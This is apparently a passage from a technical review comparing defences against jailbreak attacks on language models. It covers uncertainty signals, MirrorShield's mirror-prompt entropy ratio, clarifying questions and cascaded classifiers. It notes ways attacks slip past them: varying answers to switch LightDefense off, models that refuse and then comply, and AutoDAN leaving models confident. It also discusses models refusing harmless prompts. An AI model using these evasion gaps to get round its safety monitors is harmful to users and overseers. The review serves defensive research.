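Yang and colleagues found that harmfulness ratings from an automated tool fell as uncertainty rose, with a correlation of −0.86. This could happen if the model refuses every altered version of a harmful prompt in similar words, or if an attack reliably forces the same agreeable answer. The finding doesn't contradict SENTRY's results, because SENTRY measures surprisal within a single answer. But an attack that made the answers vary would turn LightDefense off, and a question such as "At what temperature does water boil?" could turn it on, because the answer stays the same however someone words the question.

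With the defence, five kinds of attack on Vicuna 7B succeeded at most 2% of the time, down from 83–100%. The model still answered 96.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 97.8% without the defence and 62.2% when the defence's strength was fixed. Using the uncertainty score to set the strength therefore helped the model keep answering harmless prompts, at least on this collection.

The attack results are harder to trust, because Yang and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the answer contained a refusal phrase, and LightDefense pushes the model to open with such phrases. They acknowledge that the model sometimes refuses at first and then complies, and a keyword search would wrongly count those cases as safe. They also report a surprisingly small increase of 1% in the time per token, which probably leaves out the repeated runs needed for the uncertainty score.

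### Comparing the prompt with a harmless counterpart

A high score is hard to interpret if unusual grammar alone could have caused it. Pu and colleagues' proposed defence, MirrorShield, deals with this by generating "mirrors", harmless prompts with the same length and grammar as the original. A mirror of "How do I bake bread?" might be "How do we paint walls?" An 11-billion-parameter model writes the candidates, and GPT-4o checks that they match the original and don't have a negative tone.

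The system then compares how widely the model spreads its attention over each text. If $H(x)$ is the attention entropy for the prompt and $H(m_1)$ and $H(m_2)$ are the values for two mirrors, the score is

$$\text{RIU} = \frac{\lvert H(m_1) - H(m_2)\rvert}{\lvert H(x) - H(m_1)\rvert}.$$

For a harmless prompt, the two differences should be similar and the ratio close to 1. If the mirrors score 2.0 and 2.1 and the prompt scores 2.5, the ratio is 0.2. The system flags any prompt with a ratio below about 0.8, then simplifies the prompt and questions the model about it until the ratio rises above that threshold.

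The ten attacks' average success rate fell from 31.5% to 0.6% on Llama 2, from 73.4% to 3.6% on Vicuna and from 72.7% to 2.2% on Mistral. Llama 2's share of wins on harmless instructions fell by only about one percentage point. Pu and colleagues report about 6% more time per token but, as with LightDefense, this figure may not include all the extra work. Each prompt also requires mirrors from a large model, a check by GPT-4o and at least two extra passes through the main model.

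The ratio could be unstable, because it will be close to zero even for a harmless prompt if two mirrors happen to have almost the same entropy. The threshold also has to be quite exact. On 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts, accuracy was 97% at a threshold of 0.80 but only 75% at 0.90. A mirror copies the grammar of a prompt but consists of ordinary text, so an encoded but harmless question might still look very different from its mirrors.

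### Asking the user

A service could also ask the user what an unclear prompt means. This takes one short reply from the model and one more message from the user, and the answer gives the service a plainer request to judge. Someone who wrote awkwardly can explain what they meant, so the service doesn't have to rely on a model to rewrite the prompt without knowing its intended meaning. But an attacker can lie and also learns from the question that the prompt looked suspicious.

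There is little evidence on how well this works. At SENTRY's threshold, it would also interrupt many people who had asked a clear question.

### Passing the case to a stronger classifier

Some production classifiers, such as Anthropic's, already work in stages. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe that uses little compute and has two thresholds. The probe classifies clear cases and passes those that score between the thresholds to a language model that uses more compute. Widening the range between the thresholds sends more cases to the language model, which should reduce missed attacks, but the benefit can be small. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), widening a similar range changed F1 by only a few thousandths on four of five kinds of content.

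The simplest way to use an uncertainty signal is to run a second check on every request it flags and block only those the check also flags. If the two stages make mistakes independently, the system's false-positive rate and recall are each the product of the corresponding rates for the two stages.

Suppose again that 100 of a service's 10,000 prompts are attacks. A cheap signal flags 25% of the harmless prompts and 80% of the attacks. A costlier check has a false-positive rate of 1% and catches 90% of the attacks it sees:

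| System | Prompts sent to the check | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal alone | 0 | 80 | 2,475 |
| Check alone | 10,000 | 90 | 99 |
| Signal, then check | 2,555 | 72 | 25 |

The two-stage system runs the expensive check about a quarter as often as a system that uses only the check, and it raises about a quarter as many false alarms. But it catches 18 fewer attacks, and its false-positive rate of 0.25% is still five times that of Anthropic's final version. If one check costs more than about four times as much as calculating the signal once, the checks still account for most of the total cost.

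The figure of 25 false alarms assumes that the check's mistakes on harmless prompts are independent of the signal. If the signal flags every harmless prompt that the check gets wrong, all 99 false alarms remain. This could happen if both stages react to odd wording. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that two models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs, even with different prompts.

The second stage also can't catch an attack that the first never passes on. A system could instead run the second check on the prompts that the first stage doesn't flag, and block whatever either stage flags. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports that, in a test on images with text, this raised recall from 88.0% to 92.3%, but the false-positive rate rose from 2.6% to 4.3% and 58% of requests needed the second check.

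How many attacks a low-compute first stage misses depends on how well it detects unfamiliar ones. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested this on web traffic, using a first stage that passed the 20% of requests it rated most suspicious to a stronger model. For one type of attack absent from the training data, the stronger model flagged 99% of cases on its own, but only 19% when placed behind a simple text classifier and 79% behind a better one. An uncertainty signal used as the first stage would similarly miss attacks that leave the main model confident, such as AutoDAN on Vicuna.
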